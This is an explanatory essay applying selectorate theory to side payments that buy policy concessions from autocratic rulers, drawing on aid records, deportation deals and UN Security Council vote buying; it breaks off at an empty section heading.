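# Paying Autocratic Rulers to Keep International Agreements

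## Rulers, their supporters and side payments

A side payment is anything of value that a government receives for joining or keeping an agreement it would otherwise refuse or break. The payer is the government, or group of governments, that provides it. Such payments are common. Rich countries cover developing countries' costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) reports that they had put $2.27 billion into the fund for this purpose by July 2007. Many states that serve in multinational military coalitions receive cash or a concession on another international issue in return, a practice that *Buying Allies* (2019) examines. An aid-for-policy deal is an exchange in which one government gives resources and the other changes a policy. The term comes from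 *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2007), in which the political scientists Bueno de Mesquita and Smith modelled "foreign-aid-for-policy deals".

Selectorate theory is an attempt to explain why some rulers sell policy more cheaply than others. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith developed it with Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, and the four set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory concerns how rulers keep power in general, but it bears on side payments because it implies that a ruler who depends on few supporters can compensate them for a policy change with a modest sum.

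### The people a ruler has to satisfy

The theory assumes that rulers want to stay in office, since they must hold power to do anything else with it. Two groups decide whether they succeed. The selectorate is everyone who has a formal or practical role in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the smallest set of selectorate members whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. The sizes of the two groups are usually written as S and W.

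In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules fix the size of the winning coalition. The coalition can be smaller than a majority. A prime minister who needs half the seats in parliament, each won with half the votes in a district, can govern with the support of about a quarter of the voters. In an autocracy the selectorate may consist of people with a certain military rank or a party card, and the winning coalition may be a few hundred officers, officials and relatives. A small-coalition ruler is one who needs few supporters to stay in power, as in a military regime, a monarchy or a personal dictatorship. Small-coalition regimes differ in the size of their selectorates. A monarch may draw supporters from a few noble families, while the head of a one-party state can pick them from millions of party members.

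Rulers keep their supporters loyal with two kinds of reward. Private goods, such as cash, contracts, government posts or a monopoly on importing cement, go only to chosen supporters. Public goods, such as security, clean air or the rule of law, reach everyone in the country. Most policies provide both. A defence budget protects the whole population and also enriches contractors, by an amount that depends on whether the government puts the contracts out to tender or gives them to friends.

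Suppose a ruler can either divide $100 million among his supporters or spend it on a public good, such as a clean water supply, that is worth $50 to each person in the country. If the ruler needs 1,000 supporters, each would get $100,000 and would prefer the money to the water. If he needs 10 million, each would get only $10 and would prefer the water. With 2 million supporters, each share would be $50, and they would value the two equally. This example scales up one in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), which used a budget of $1,000 and coalitions of 10 and 100 supporters.

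In the full model, rulers spend on both public goods and private payments to supporters. They divide the money so that the last dollar spent on public goods pleases a supporter exactly as much as the last dollar split among all W supporters. As W grows, each supporter's share of a dollar shrinks and buys less loyalty, so rulers shift spending towards public goods. This shift does not depend on the ruler's character, so the same person would govern differently with a different coalition.

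Critics have focused on this part of the theory. Arena and Nicoletti (2014) rebuilt it from its core assumptions, without some modelling choices that those assumptions do not justify. Their versions do not clearly predict that rulers with broader coalitions will rely on public goods. Such rulers may rely more on club goods, which benefit a group and exclude everyone else. In *Winning Coalition Size, State Capacity, and Time Horizons* (2015), Cao and Ward modified the theory and applied it to environmental policy. In their version, the effect of coalition size depends on how capable the state is and how far ahead the ruler looks. Clarke and Stone also argued in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that the statistical technique behind the original tests biases the results.

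The case for paying small-coalition rulers holds despite much of this, because it does not require autocracies to be bad at supplying clean water. It rests only on the fact that a sum too small for 10 million people to notice can make a thousand people rich, and on the assumption that the ruler depends on those thousand.

### Why supporters accept less than the ruler could pay

A ruler with $100 million and 1,000 supporters could pay each supporter $100,000. In the model, the ruler pays much less and keeps the rest, because supporters know they are easy to replace.

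In each round of the model, the ruler names a coalition and an offer. A challenger then makes a counter-offer to a rival coalition, which must include at least one of the ruler's supporters. The challenger's best bid is to promise the entire budget, but that promise covers only one round. Once in office, the challenger learns who his natural friends are and rebuilds the coalition around them. A supporter who defected has only a W/S chance of being among them, so the risk of exclusion is 1 − W/S. The sitting ruler has already chosen her friends, so a supporter who stays can count on being paid in the next round too.

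A stripped-down case with private goods only shows how large the effect can be. Let R be the yearly budget and g the yearly payment to each supporter, and let δ (delta) be the present value of a dollar due next year. Loyalty is worth g every year for ever, or g/(1 − δ). Defection is worth R/W at once, followed by a W/S chance of receiving g in every later year. Setting the two equal gives the smallest payment that keeps a supporter loyal:

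g = (1 − δ)(R/W) / (1 − δW/S)

Suppose a ruler has an annual budget of $100 million, 1,000 supporters and δ = 0.8. If the selectorate has 2,000 members, a defector has an even chance of a place under the next ruler, so the ruler must pay each supporter $33,333 a year to keep them loyal. That totals about $33 million and leaves the ruler about $67 million. If the selectorate has a million members, the defector's chance is one in a thousand, and the ruler only has to pay each supporter about $20,000, which leaves about $80 million.

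This effect, called the loyalty effect, is strongest where the coalition is small and the selectorate large. A bigger coalition weakens it because a defector is more likely to find a place under the new ruler, and because exclusion hurts less when most rewards are public goods that outsiders also enjoy. Patience strengthens it because supporters who care a lot about future years have more to lose from exclusion, so they accept less now. If δ were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the ruler with the selectorate of one million would have to spend $50 million.

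Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that rulers can keep their surplus in reserve to compensate supporters when something goes wrong. They offer this as conjecture, since the ruler in their model never loses office. The effect also depends on supporters owing their position to the ruler. A general whose troops would follow him under any government faces a smaller risk of exclusion than W/S implies, so he can charge more for his loyalty.

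The loyalty effect can help or hinder a payer. Supporters who have no better alternative to the ruler will accept an unwelcome concession in return for a little compensation. But a ruler who already keeps most of the budget is not short of money, and may be able to pocket a payment meant for the supporters.

### Why an agreement can leave a ruler worse off

Countries may need to be paid to join a safety agreement even though it is supposed to make everyone safer. Part of the reason applies to all countries, whoever rules them. A global public good benefits people everywhere, whichever country supplies it. In the basic model of Harstad's *The Politics of Global Public Goods* (2024), a country left to itself contributes until the cost of one more unit of effort equals the benefit to itself. The world would do best if the country continued until the cost equalled the benefit to all n countries,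 which is n times as large. Each government ignores the benefit to other countries, so each contributes too little.

An agreement can require all countries to do more, but some then lose from it. Harstad considers a project that needs every country's consent and that countries value differently. If each country independently has a 90 percent chance of gaining, the chance that all of them gain is about 12 percent with 20 countries and about half of one percent with 50. Yet the total gain grows with every country the project covers. In principle, side payments remove this obstacle, because as long as total gains exceed total losses, the winners can compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

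AI safety has the same structure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting of scientists, points out that misuse or a malfunction in one place can cause harm anywhere. A government that restrains its own developers therefore carries the burden alone, while the whole world shares the benefit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that only 7 of the 193 members of the United Nations have so far taken part in all seven major recent initiatives on governing AI, and that 118, most of them in the Global South, have taken part in none. That count does not separate governments that refused from those that were never asked, so it is poor evidence of how many would want payment.

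Selectorate theory adds a reason that concerns the ruler rather than the country. In a hypothetical country of 20 million people, an agreement would give each person extra safety worth $10 a year, for a national gain of $200 million. To comply, the ruler must close a business that brings his 1,000 supporters a total of $20 million a year. Each supporter would gain $10 a year in safety but lose $20,000 in income. The ruler would therefore risk losing office by signing, even though the country would gain ten times what the agreement costs. He could compensate his supporters from his surplus, but he regards that money as his own and has no reason to spend it if he can get someone else to pay.

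In a democracy, the government needs the support of voters who gain from the agreement, so the gap between the country's interests and the government's is probably narrower. However, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue in *A Political Economy of Aid* (2009) that governments with large coalitions find it hard to compensate their supporters for an unpopular concession, because they reward them mainly with public goods. A ruler who rewards supporters with private goods can give them part of the aid.

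They also conclude that such trades benefit the leaders on both sides and harm the citizens of the country that receives the aid. The harm is less clear in a safety agreement, since those citizens get some of the safety, but the money may still help a ruler they don't want stay in office.

### Joining and complying

Participation is joining an agreement, and compliance is doing what it requires. A payer who confuses them can easily pay for the wrong one. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries, illustrates the difference. The United States did not take part. Canada did, and had to cut its emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level in 2008 to 2012, but in 2005 it was emitting 30 percent more than its target allowed. By the time Barrett wrote, its government had given up on the target.

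Russia joined the Kyoto Protocol and complied with it without having to cut its emissions. The treaty capped them at their base-year level, but by 2005 they were already almost 29 percent lower, and Russia could sell the unused allowance. This spare allowance was in effect a side payment, and Barrett gives it as the reason Russia took part. He concludes that a treaty has to secure participation and compliance while also requiring a substantial change in behaviour, and that efforts to achieve one of these tend to shift the problem to the others. The Montreal Protocol achieved all three, but it combined payments for developing countries with a ban on trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so its success does not prove that payments alone would have been enough.

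A payer therefore has two questions to answer about a small-coalition ruler: will he sell, and will he deliver?

Theory is fairly encouraging about whether rulers will sell policy concessions for aid. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2007) expect aid to go to rulers who have few resources, a small coalition and a large selectorate, so long as the concession is not too politically damaging. American aid records from the decades after the Second World War fit their predictions. Bargaining can raise the price, because a government that expects compensation has a motive to look reluctant. Harstad shows that voters may even choose negotiators who value an agreement less than the voters do, in order to extract more, and that when very many countries negotiate, this can make the outcome worse than if side payments were banned. A ruler who answers to a few hundred supporters has the same motive to exaggerate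 what those supporters would lose.

Whether rulers deliver what they promised is harder to judge, and cannot be determined from records of who received aid. No world government can make a ruler keep his promise, and once the other countries have done their part, his best move in that round is to go back to what he was doing before. Kapstein, in *Side Payments in World Politics* (2025), treats this as a problem of credibility, because side payments need binding agreements to be effective and it is unclear what could make an agreement between states binding. According to Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results*, he recommends thinking of side payments as a flow, since a country may need continuous inducement to stay in an agreement, and he expects the instalments to be small. Paying in instalments allows the payer to withhold money if the ruler breaks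 his promise, but it also exposes the ruler to the risk that the payer will not keep paying. He has reason to worry about this, because industrial countries have paid the Global South billions less in climate finance than they promised.

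## Working out what a concession costs

A ruler will sell a policy only if the payment leaves him at least as secure in office as he was before. The minimum price is the smallest payment that does this. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith modelled this trade in 2007 and again in 2009, and a simplified version of their two models shows what determines the price.

### The model step by step

The players are two leaders who both want to stay in office. One can offer the other aid in return for a change of policy. If the other leader accepts, he takes the money and makes the change. Both leaders then have to keep their supporters loyal with the money they have.

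The 2009 article assumes that the concession is good for everyone in the payer's country and bad for everyone in the seller's. *Lit in review* (2010), a blog post on the article, is sceptical of this assumption because it implies that the reforms the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund ask of poor countries harm those countries. Tan, in *International Aid and Democracy Promotion* (2021), defends it by comparing aid to a bribe. Nobody bribes an official to make a decision he would make anyway, and a government has no reason to pay for a policy that another government already wants. The United States gave Pakistan aid for cooperating against the Taliban, who were popular there, but it did not need to pay Britain, which joined the campaign willingly.

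The argument needs only the ruler's supporters to lose, as in the earlier example of a safety agreement.

Let s be the loss to each supporter, which measures the concession's salience. A payment of A dollars gives each of the W supporters A/W. This makes up for the loss if A/W is at least s, so:

minimum price = W × s

The same result follows from the earlier condition for keeping a supporter loyal. Suppose the concession costs each supporter s every year, and a challenger promises to cancel the deal. Supporters then have more reason to defect, because helping the challenger into office also ends the concession. To offset this, the ruler has to add exactly s to each supporter's yearly payment. If the challenger would have to keep the concession, supporters could not escape it by defecting, and the ruler could keep them loyal for less. A policy that no successor can easily reverse should therefore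 have a lower minimum price.

The payer's leader makes a similar calculation. Suppose she has P supporters and the concession is worth v dollars to each of them. She could have divided the money among them instead, so the deal strengthens her only if v is more than A/P, which means that she must pay less than P × v. A deal is possible when her limit is above the seller's minimum price:

P × v > W × s

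A democratic leader with 100 million supporters who each value the concession at $10 can pay up to $1 billion. An autocrat with 1,000 supporters who value it just as highly would pay no more than $10,000. This is why, in the theory, democracies typically buy concessions from autocracies. The democratic leader's limit would be a little lower if she could spend the money on a public good that her supporters prefer to their share of the cash.

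The price of a concession does not include losses to people outside the ruler's winning coalition. If a ruler with 1,000 supporters makes a concession that costs 10 million other people $100 each, they lose $1 billion and he does not have to compensate them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think this explains why many people in poor countries hate the United States and also want to live there. In their view, these people resent the policies the United States buys from their rulers, but would like the public goods that a government with a large coalition provides.

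### Why small coalitions sell more often and large ones get more

In this invented example, a concession costs each of a ruler's supporters $10,000, and a $4 billion public project, such as a national power grid, would be worth $10,000 to each of them. The ruler can compensate his supporters with private payments or with the project, and the minimum price is the cost of the cheaper option.

| Supporters (W) | Private payments | Public project | Minimum price |
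|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10 million | $4 billion | $10 million |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion |
| 400,000 | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |

The minimum price for the ruler with a million supporters is 400 times the price for the ruler with 1,000. A payer who values the concession at $1 billion can buy it only from the ruler with 1,000 supporters, while one who values it at $5 billion can buy it from either. In this example the price stops rising at 400,000 supporters, because the project costs the same however many people use it. In the published models, rulers mix the two kinds of goods, and the price keeps rising with W.

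The example helps explain two findings from the aid records that seem contradictory. Poor countries with small coalitions are the most likely to get aid, but among the countries that get it, those with larger coalitions get more. Suppose ten concessions are worth $0.5 billion, $1 billion, $1.5 billion and so on up to $5 billion to the payer. She can afford to buy all ten from the ruler with 1,000 supporters, for as little as $100 million altogether. Only the three most valuable are worth the minimum price of the ruler with a million supporters, but those three cost at least $12 billion.

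Salience has the same effect. The more a concession hurts the supporters, the fewer payers can afford it and the more it costs those who can.

A concession costs more when the ruler's budget is larger or the selectorate is smaller, because an extra dollar means less to supporters who already have many. Suppose a supporter dislikes a concession as much as losing a tenth of his income, so the ruler must raise that income by a ninth to compensate him. In the earlier example, a ruler with a budget of $100 million, 1,000 supporters and a selectorate of one million paid each supporter about $20,000 a year. He would have to pay each one roughly $2,200 more, or $2.2 million in all. With a selectorate of 2,000, each supporter already receives $33,333, and the price rises to $3.7 million. Doubling the budget doubles the supporters' incomes and therefore the price.

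### Between the minimum price and the payer's limit

If a payer values a concession at $1 billion and the ruler would accept no less than $10 million for it, both would gain from any price in between. The model gives this range, and the actual price within it depends on bargaining. In an essay reposted in thirdwave's *Foreign Aid* (2015), Bueno de Mesquita writes that donors get their concessions at the lowest possible price, and suggests that this may be why they spend so little on aid.

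In *Bargaining power and U.S. military aid in the post-cold war era*, Wang (2021) tried to measure whether the United States or the recipient does better in bargaining over military aid. The statistical model starts with a baseline, the amount of aid predicted by a country's characteristics. It then adds a term for the recipient's success in pushing the amount up, subtracts another for American success in pushing it down, and treats the rest as noise. The United States had a slight advantage, paying 4 percent less than the baseline on average and 6 percent less in the median case, but results varied a good deal, and some recipients did better than the United States.

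These estimates cannot show that payers get close to the minimum price, because the baseline is an average of past bargains. If the United States overpaid everyone, the baseline would be too high and the overpayment would not show up. The method also infers the two sides' success from the pattern of unexplained differences in aid, assuming that both follow a particular mathematical distribution.

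A ruler who can offer several concessions is in a stronger position. The United States refused to cut aid to Egypt after the coup of 2013, but quickly withdrew aid from Fiji after the coup of 2006. Tan argues that a country like Egypt can resist pressure to democratise because it offers something donors want more, such as military cooperation. Fiji had little else to offer. The ruler picks the concession that hurts him and his supporters least, and the payer may have to accept it. That is unlikely to be political reform, which can enlarge his coalition or remove him from power.

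### Rival payers and payers who want the same thing

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended the theory in 2016 to several payers, who may compete or collaborate. Suppose the United States values a concession at $1 billion and the ruler's minimum price is $10 million, but a rival power would pay up to $600 million to keep the policy as it is. The ruler can now earn $600 million by doing nothing. The United States has to offer more than $610 million to win, enough to match the rival and compensate the ruler's supporters. If the rival would pay $1.2 billion, the United States cannot win, and the rival has to spend about $990 million to keep the policy unchanged.

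The size of the winning coalition hardly matters in this contest. With 100 supporters instead of 1,000, the minimum price would fall from $10 million to $1 million, but the American bid would still have to exceed $601 million. The claim that small-coalition rulers are cheap holds only if nobody else is bidding for them. According to Tan, the 2016 work found that the United States paid more aid for smaller concessions during the Cold War because the Soviet Union was an alternative donor. That finding concerns security concessions, where the two powers wanted opposite things.

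Meyer and Wesseler (2025), in *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks*, put a number on the cost of this rivalry. In their model, each country takes a position between the United States and the Soviet Union, and payments pull it one way or the other:

log-odds of siding with the United States = starting position + β log(American payment) − β* log(Soviet payment)

The two β terms measure how effective each side's money is. If they are equal, only the ratio of the two payments matters, so when one side doubles its spending, the other has to double its own to return the country to where it was.

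The data cover American loans and grants as well as Soviet aid, and the Soviet figures come from declassified CIA reports. The pair measured alignment by votes in the UN General Assembly. Because a country's politics can affect both its votes and its aid, they estimated the effect of aid using changes in what each superpower gave to other countries in the same region, which mostly reflected priorities in Washington or Moscow. Doubling aid moved a recipient's alignment by about 2.5 percent of a standard deviation, whichever superpower gave it. For the United States, that is about 1 percent of the distance between a neutral country and the average NATO member.

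At that rate, alignment is very expensive. But a country's general alignment is worth much more than one base or one vote, so a single concession may still be cheap. Meyer and Wesseler also find that payments were largest where the superpowers were evenly matched. Neither superpower gave much aid to Latin America, where the United States was dominant. They calculate that American aid brought geopolitical benefits worth about five times its cost. But they inferred how much the superpowers valued alignment from the superpowers' behaviour, including what they paid for it, so this figure should not reassure a payer much.

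They then used the model to simulate shutting down USAID, the American aid agency. In most countries, the simulation shows China spending less, rather than spending more to fill the gap, because it can buy alignment more cheaply without a rival bidder.

Payers who want the same concession have the opposite problem, because each would like the other to pay more. If a ruler's minimum price is $10 million and two governments each value the concession at $6 million, they could buy it together, but neither would buy it alone. Williams, in *A Strategic Political Economy of Aid*, models both situations with a number, η (eta), that measures how much one donor's aid helps or hinders another. If η is 0.5, a partner's $10 million does as much for a government's aims as $5 million of its own, so the government can move money elsewhere. If η is −0.5, a rival's $10 million cancels out $5 million of the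 government's own aid, so the government has reason to give more.

Williams shows that the joint plan that is best for the donors as a group can leave one of them worse off than no plan at all, and that donor has no reason to sign. The donors might then need to make side payments among themselves before they can offer one to anyone else.

In *Competition and Buck-passing in the Political Economy of Aid*, Williams (2022) looked for the two kinds of behaviour in the aid commitments of 29 donors from 1995 to 2014. When recipients were in great need, donors competed if they had strong interests of their own, such as trade or an alliance, and left the aid to others if their interests were weak. A group of payers should therefore expect trouble recruiting members who would find the concession only mildly useful.

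### What the aid records show

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith used USAID records for the 2007 article and tested the 2009 version on aid from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1960 and 2001. They looked separately at which countries received aid and how much they got. Poor countries with small coalitions were more likely to get aid but got less of it, and the amount rose with the salience of the concession. In the USAID records, the amount also fell as the selectorate grew.

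*Lit in review* includes a figure from the 2009 article that shows how total aid varies with a country's wealth. Aid rises with income up to about $1,000 per head, because the higher price of each concession outweighs the fall in the number of deals. Above that level, so few deals are worth making that total aid falls.

A recipient's wealth is also the best test of a rival explanation, that donors give aid out of charity. Both explanations predict that poor countries are most likely to receive aid. But a charitable donor would give less to better-off recipients, and the records show that they get more. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith conclude that OECD members have little humanitarian motive. According to Bueno de Mesquita's essay, even the Scandinavian countries give disproportionately to small dictatorships and seem to get trade concessions in return.

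That conclusion probably goes too far. *How Do Political Changes Influence U.S. Bilateral Aid Allocations?* (Fleck and Kilby, 2005) studied American aid to 119 countries from 1960 to 1997 and found evidence that development needs, strategic importance, commercial importance and democracy all influenced it. *Aid is Not Oil* (Bermeo, 2016) questions the assumption that donors always want costly policy favours, since some want the recipient to democratise. A donor can buy policy from one country and help the poor in another, and adding the two kinds of aid together hides these separate motives.

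Another difficulty is that nobody records what the donor was buying. Richer countries may get more aid because their rulers charge more, as the theory has it, or because their concessions are worth more to the donor. Egypt, for example, gets a great deal of aid, but it also made peace with Israel, which few other governments could offer. Bueno de Mesquita's essay says that the more valuable the concession, the more aid a country gets. The results hold when Egypt and Israel are left out, but the same problem could arise less visibly elsewhere. The records support the general pattern of who sells concessions and who gets more aid, but they do not provide a price per supporter.

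### Counting the supporters

To estimate W × s, a payer needs a number for W, and this is where the theory is hardest to apply. The original studies gave each country a score between 0 and 1 instead of counting its key supporters. A country got a quarter of a point for each of four features, such as not being a military regime and having open competition for the top job. A country with 500 key supporters and one with 50,000 could easily get the same score, though for the same s, the formula makes the second country's price a hundred times higher.

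Clarke and Stone object to how the original tests used this score. Large coalitions and democracy tend to go together, so the tests had to separate their effects. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues first used coalition and selectorate size to predict how democratic each country was, then controlled only for the part of democracy that these did not predict. This attributes to coalition size the effects of everything it shares with democracy, such as a free press or independent courts. Clarke and Stone criticized the tests in *The Logic of Political Survival*, which are mostly about how rulers govern at home, but their objection also weakens the aid results insofar as coalition size there stands in for democracy in general.

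A payer choosing among autocracies has a more serious problem. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson (2015) doubt that selectorate theory does much to explain how one autocracy differs from another. Most of the evidence for the theory comes from comparing democracies with autocracies, which does little to show whether a junta is cheaper than a one-party state. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since proposed a new indicator of coalition size and tested it against standard measures of regime type, but it is still an index and does not give a number of people.

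Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have shown that it is possible to count the support a leader needs where the rules are public. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, they worked out how many seats the president's party needed to control parliament after the 2005 election. A majority was 162 of 323 members. Voters filled 232 seats directly, and parties received another 75 seats for women in proportion to how many of the 232 they won. The president could also rely on the remaining 16 members, who were appointed by him or Zanzibar's assembly or sat by right of office. If his party won X of the directly elected seats, it would have X + 75(X/232) + 16 votes, which reaches 162 when X is 111. The president could therefore control parliament with less than half of the directly elected seats, and in races with ten or more parties a candidate could win a seat with well under half of the votes.

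They then compared districts. Where a small number of votes was enough to win, the government relied more on private goods such as maize vouchers. Where winning took more votes, people had better access to health care and more homes had electricity. The winning party's total vote, which other theories treat as important, generally made no difference. Comparing districts avoids many of the problems of comparing whole countries, but Tanzania was a fairly democratic state with published election results, and the same calculation can't be done for a general who depends on other generals.

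The selectorate is also hard to count. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith distinguish the nominal selectorate, everyone with a legal say in choosing the ruler, from the true selectorate, the people with a prominent role in the choice. In a one-party state that holds elections, every adult may belong to the nominal selectorate but only party members to the true one. A payer who counts voters there will overestimate how replaceable the ruler's supporters are, and so underestimate the price the ruler will accept.

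Even a poor estimate can be useful if the payer's limit is high enough. Suppose analysts can only narrow the size of a ruler's coalition to between 300 and 10,000 people, each of whom would lose $10,000. The minimum price is then between $3 million and $100 million. A payer who values the concession at $1 billion can go ahead, though she will probably overpay. One who values it at $20 million cannot tell whether a deal is possible. The loss per supporter can be just as uncertain as the number of supporters.

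### What governments charged to take deportees

Recent American deportation agreements put prices on a fairly specific concession, accepting deportees who are not citizens of the receiving country. The Migration Policy Institute's *How the United States Is Using Third Countries to Expand Immigration Control* describes the growing number of these deportations since 2025. *Banished by Bargain*, a tracker from the advocacy groups Refugees International and Human Rights First, lists agreements with at least 35 countries. It counts more than 23,000 people sent to 26 of them and more than $49 million in direct American funding, or about $2,100 per person. A later investigation put the number of people above 25,000, according to eNCA's *US has deported 25,000 to third countries under secretive deals* (2026).

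Prices vary widely between deals. Eswatini, a small absolute monarchy, agreed to take 160 deportees for $5.1 million, according to The Citizen's *How US is using cash and threats to dump migrants in Africa* (2026). That is almost $32,000 per person. Liberia, which has an elected government, agreed to take up to 1,200 in a year, and the United States approved a payment of $5 million, according to The New York Times's *US Approved $5 Million for Liberia Amid Deportation Deal* (2026). If Liberia takes all 1,200, the price will be less than $4,200 per person.

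On a simple reading of the theory, the king should have been cheaper than the elected president, but he received about the same sum and took far fewer people. Rwanda, which also has an autocratic government, agreed to $7.5 million. These figures are a weak test of the theory because the agreements involved more than money. The Citizen's report describes threats as well as cash, and a government that fears losing trade or visas may accept less money. Eswatini has also held deportees in prison, which is a different service from admitting them to the country. Per-person prices may also mislead if the ruler's supporters object more to the agreement itself than to the number of people who arrive.

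The intended use of the money makes the comparison harder still. Liberia's payment came from a fund for migration and refugee assistance and could go towards shelters, food, job training and the immigration system. If it is spent that way, it covers the cost of looking after the deportees and compensates nobody in the winning coalition. Dividing $5 million among 1,000 supporters would give each $5,000, which might well matter to them, while dividing it among all Liberians would give each less than a dollar. Liberian officials had earlier said they received no compensation, and as long as governments hide such payments, the published prices are best read as minimums.

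The tracker also lists democracies such as Costa Rica and Poland alongside autocracies such as Equatorial Guinea and Uzbekistan. This fits the model if taking a few deportees costs most governments' supporters very little, since a low enough s makes even a large coalition affordable. Bigger concessions have a higher price. In March 2016 the European Union offered Turkey 3 billion euros for refugees living there, and up to 3 billion more, under an agreement in which Turkey took back migrants who had crossed to the Greek islands. Turkey was much richer than Eswatini or Liberia, and its government needed millions of votes, so the theory predicts a high price. But Turkey was also hosting millions of refugees, which would have been expensive under any form of government.

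All of these comparisons are between countries that differ in far more than the size of their winning coalitions. A temporary seat on the UN Security Council allows a cleaner comparison, because a government gains a valuable vote to sell for two years and then loses it.

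## What Security Council seats show about payment

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise wars. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have permanent seats and can veto resolutions. The General Assembly elects the other ten to two-year terms, five each year, and these members cannot serve consecutive terms.

In the model, a Security Council seat raises v, the value of the concession to the payer's supporters, while the ruler, his supporters and his country's needs stay much the same. Researchers can therefore compare the same country on and off the Council, instead of comparing different countries such as Eswatini and Liberia.

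### Why a seat works as a natural experiment

The effects of aid are hard to measure because the countries that receive it are often doing badly already. *Selling Out on the UN Security Council* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) compares this problem to hospitals, where people die more often than they do outside, although hospitals save lives. An ideal test would give aid to some countries at random. Council seats come fairly close to this, because they bring extra aid and countries do not win them by being poor or badly governed.

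Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested what predicts election to the Council. Large countries win seats more often than small ones. A country's level of democracy, its alliances and the aid it already receives made no significant difference, and wealth mattered only in some versions of the test. Regional customs also affect who wins. African countries mostly take turns, while Brazil, Argentina and Colombia have dominated the Latin American seats.

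Countries that had become less democratic over the previous four years were more likely to win a seat. This complicates the experiment because a loss of democracy is one of the harms that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute to holding a seat. They trace the pattern to a small number of mostly African cases and doubt that it means much, since rotation leaves little room to choose countries for their politics. Giving aid may also influence the vote. *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025) reports that countries that give more aid are more likely to win, though this should matter less for poor countries, which give little.

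Events during a term are closer to pure chance, because governments start campaigning for a seat years in advance. Kuziemko and Werker (2006) point out in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* that Cameroon and Angola could not have known beforehand that they would be members when the United States was seeking support for the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

Elected members' votes may not be worth buying. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto. One standard measure of a member's voting power is how often it would turn failure into success if the members joined the yes side in random order. An elected member does so only if it is the ninth to join and all five permanent members have already joined. By this measure, each permanent member has 19.6 percent of the power and each elected member has less than 0.2 percent.

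However, the United States wants more than a legal majority. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that a unanimous resolution raises American public support for using force by 6 to 10 percentage points. A single dissenting vote can therefore lose the United States that added support even when the resolution passes.

### How much more members receive

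Kuziemko and Werker studied American aid to developing countries from 1946 to 2001. In a simple comparison, Council members received more than four times as much as other countries. Much of that gap exists because the countries that win seats tend to get more American aid anyway. They therefore compared each country's aid during its years on the Council with its aid in other years, allowing for worldwide and regional trends. By this measure, aid was 59 percent higher during Council years, or about $16 million a year for a typical member. The estimate is imprecise and is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds.

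The extra aid that members received varied with how much the Council mattered at the time, as measured by the number of *New York Times* articles that mentioned both the United Nations and the Security Council. In the years with the least coverage, members got essentially no extra aid. In the years with the most, American aid to members rose by almost 170 percent, or about $45 million.

The timing of aid does not fit well with two explanations that don't involve payment: that membership draws attention to a country's needs, or that a country gaining influence generally attracts both aid and a seat. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before election. It rose in the year of the election, reached about double its usual level in the second year of the term, and then fell back almost to where it had started. Donors who had just learned of a country's needs are unlikely to have forgotten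 them as soon as it left the Council.

The percentages need care because Kuziemko and Werker used logarithms and counted a year without aid as a year with $1 of aid. A country that went from nothing to $1 million therefore shows an enormous increase. When they dropped the years without aid, the increase in important years was only about 40 percent, and members in quiet years got about 41 percent less than usual, which vote buying does not explain. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2013), in *Aid*, separate whether a country gets any aid from how much it gets. About 18 percent of countries below the high-income level get no American aid in a given year, compared with only about 9 percent of those elected to the Council, so part of the effect of a seat is that governments that previously had nothing worth buying now have a vote to sell.

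Payments also arrive through international organisations. Kuziemko and Werker found that UN development aid rose by 8 percent for Council members, an increase too small to distinguish from chance, but by 53 percent in important years. The increase was clearest at the children's agency UNICEF, whose aid to members rose by 63 percent in those years. Americans had led UNICEF since 1947. Aid from the World Food Programme and the UN refugee agency, where the United States had less influence, showed no such pattern.

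The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) lend far more than UNICEF gives. Earlier studies had found that Council members received more World Bank projects and more IMF programmes. Dreher, Lang and colleagues added data on how members voted, collecting 36,550 votes on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. Members that voted with the United States received more American aid and larger loans from the two institutions than other countries did, but members that voted against the United States did not.

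The United States paid its allies directly and used the World Bank and the IMF to pay countries that American voters might object to helping. American aid to Tanzania rose from $38 million to $116 million when it joined the Council in 1975. Bangladesh, which often voted against the United States in the General Assembly, lost American aid in 1979 while it was on the Council. But IMF commitments to Bangladesh rose from nothing to $85 million that year and $400 million the next, and World Bank lending also rose sharply. Dreher, Lang and colleagues suggest that the governments receiving the money may also have reason to hide these deals, since a ruler known for opposing the United States looks suspicious if he suddenly gets American aid.

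A payer can learn something about prices from this evidence, but not the minimum price of a vote. In the model, when a vote becomes more valuable to the payer (a rise in v), the most the payer would offer rises, but the minimum price stays the same. If the United States always paid the minimum, a vote on Iraq would cost no more than a vote on a minor border dispute, provided that both harmed the ruler's supporters equally. The much larger payments in important years suggest that rulers share in the gain when their vote becomes more valuable. But important votes are probably also more unpopular with the ruler's supporters, which would raise the minimum price. Payments may also be larger in those years because the United States buys more votes.

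Nearly all of this evidence concerns the United States and its allies. According to *Strategies of a Rising Power* (2025), research on whether China also rewards Council members is inconclusive.

### What the payer gets for the money

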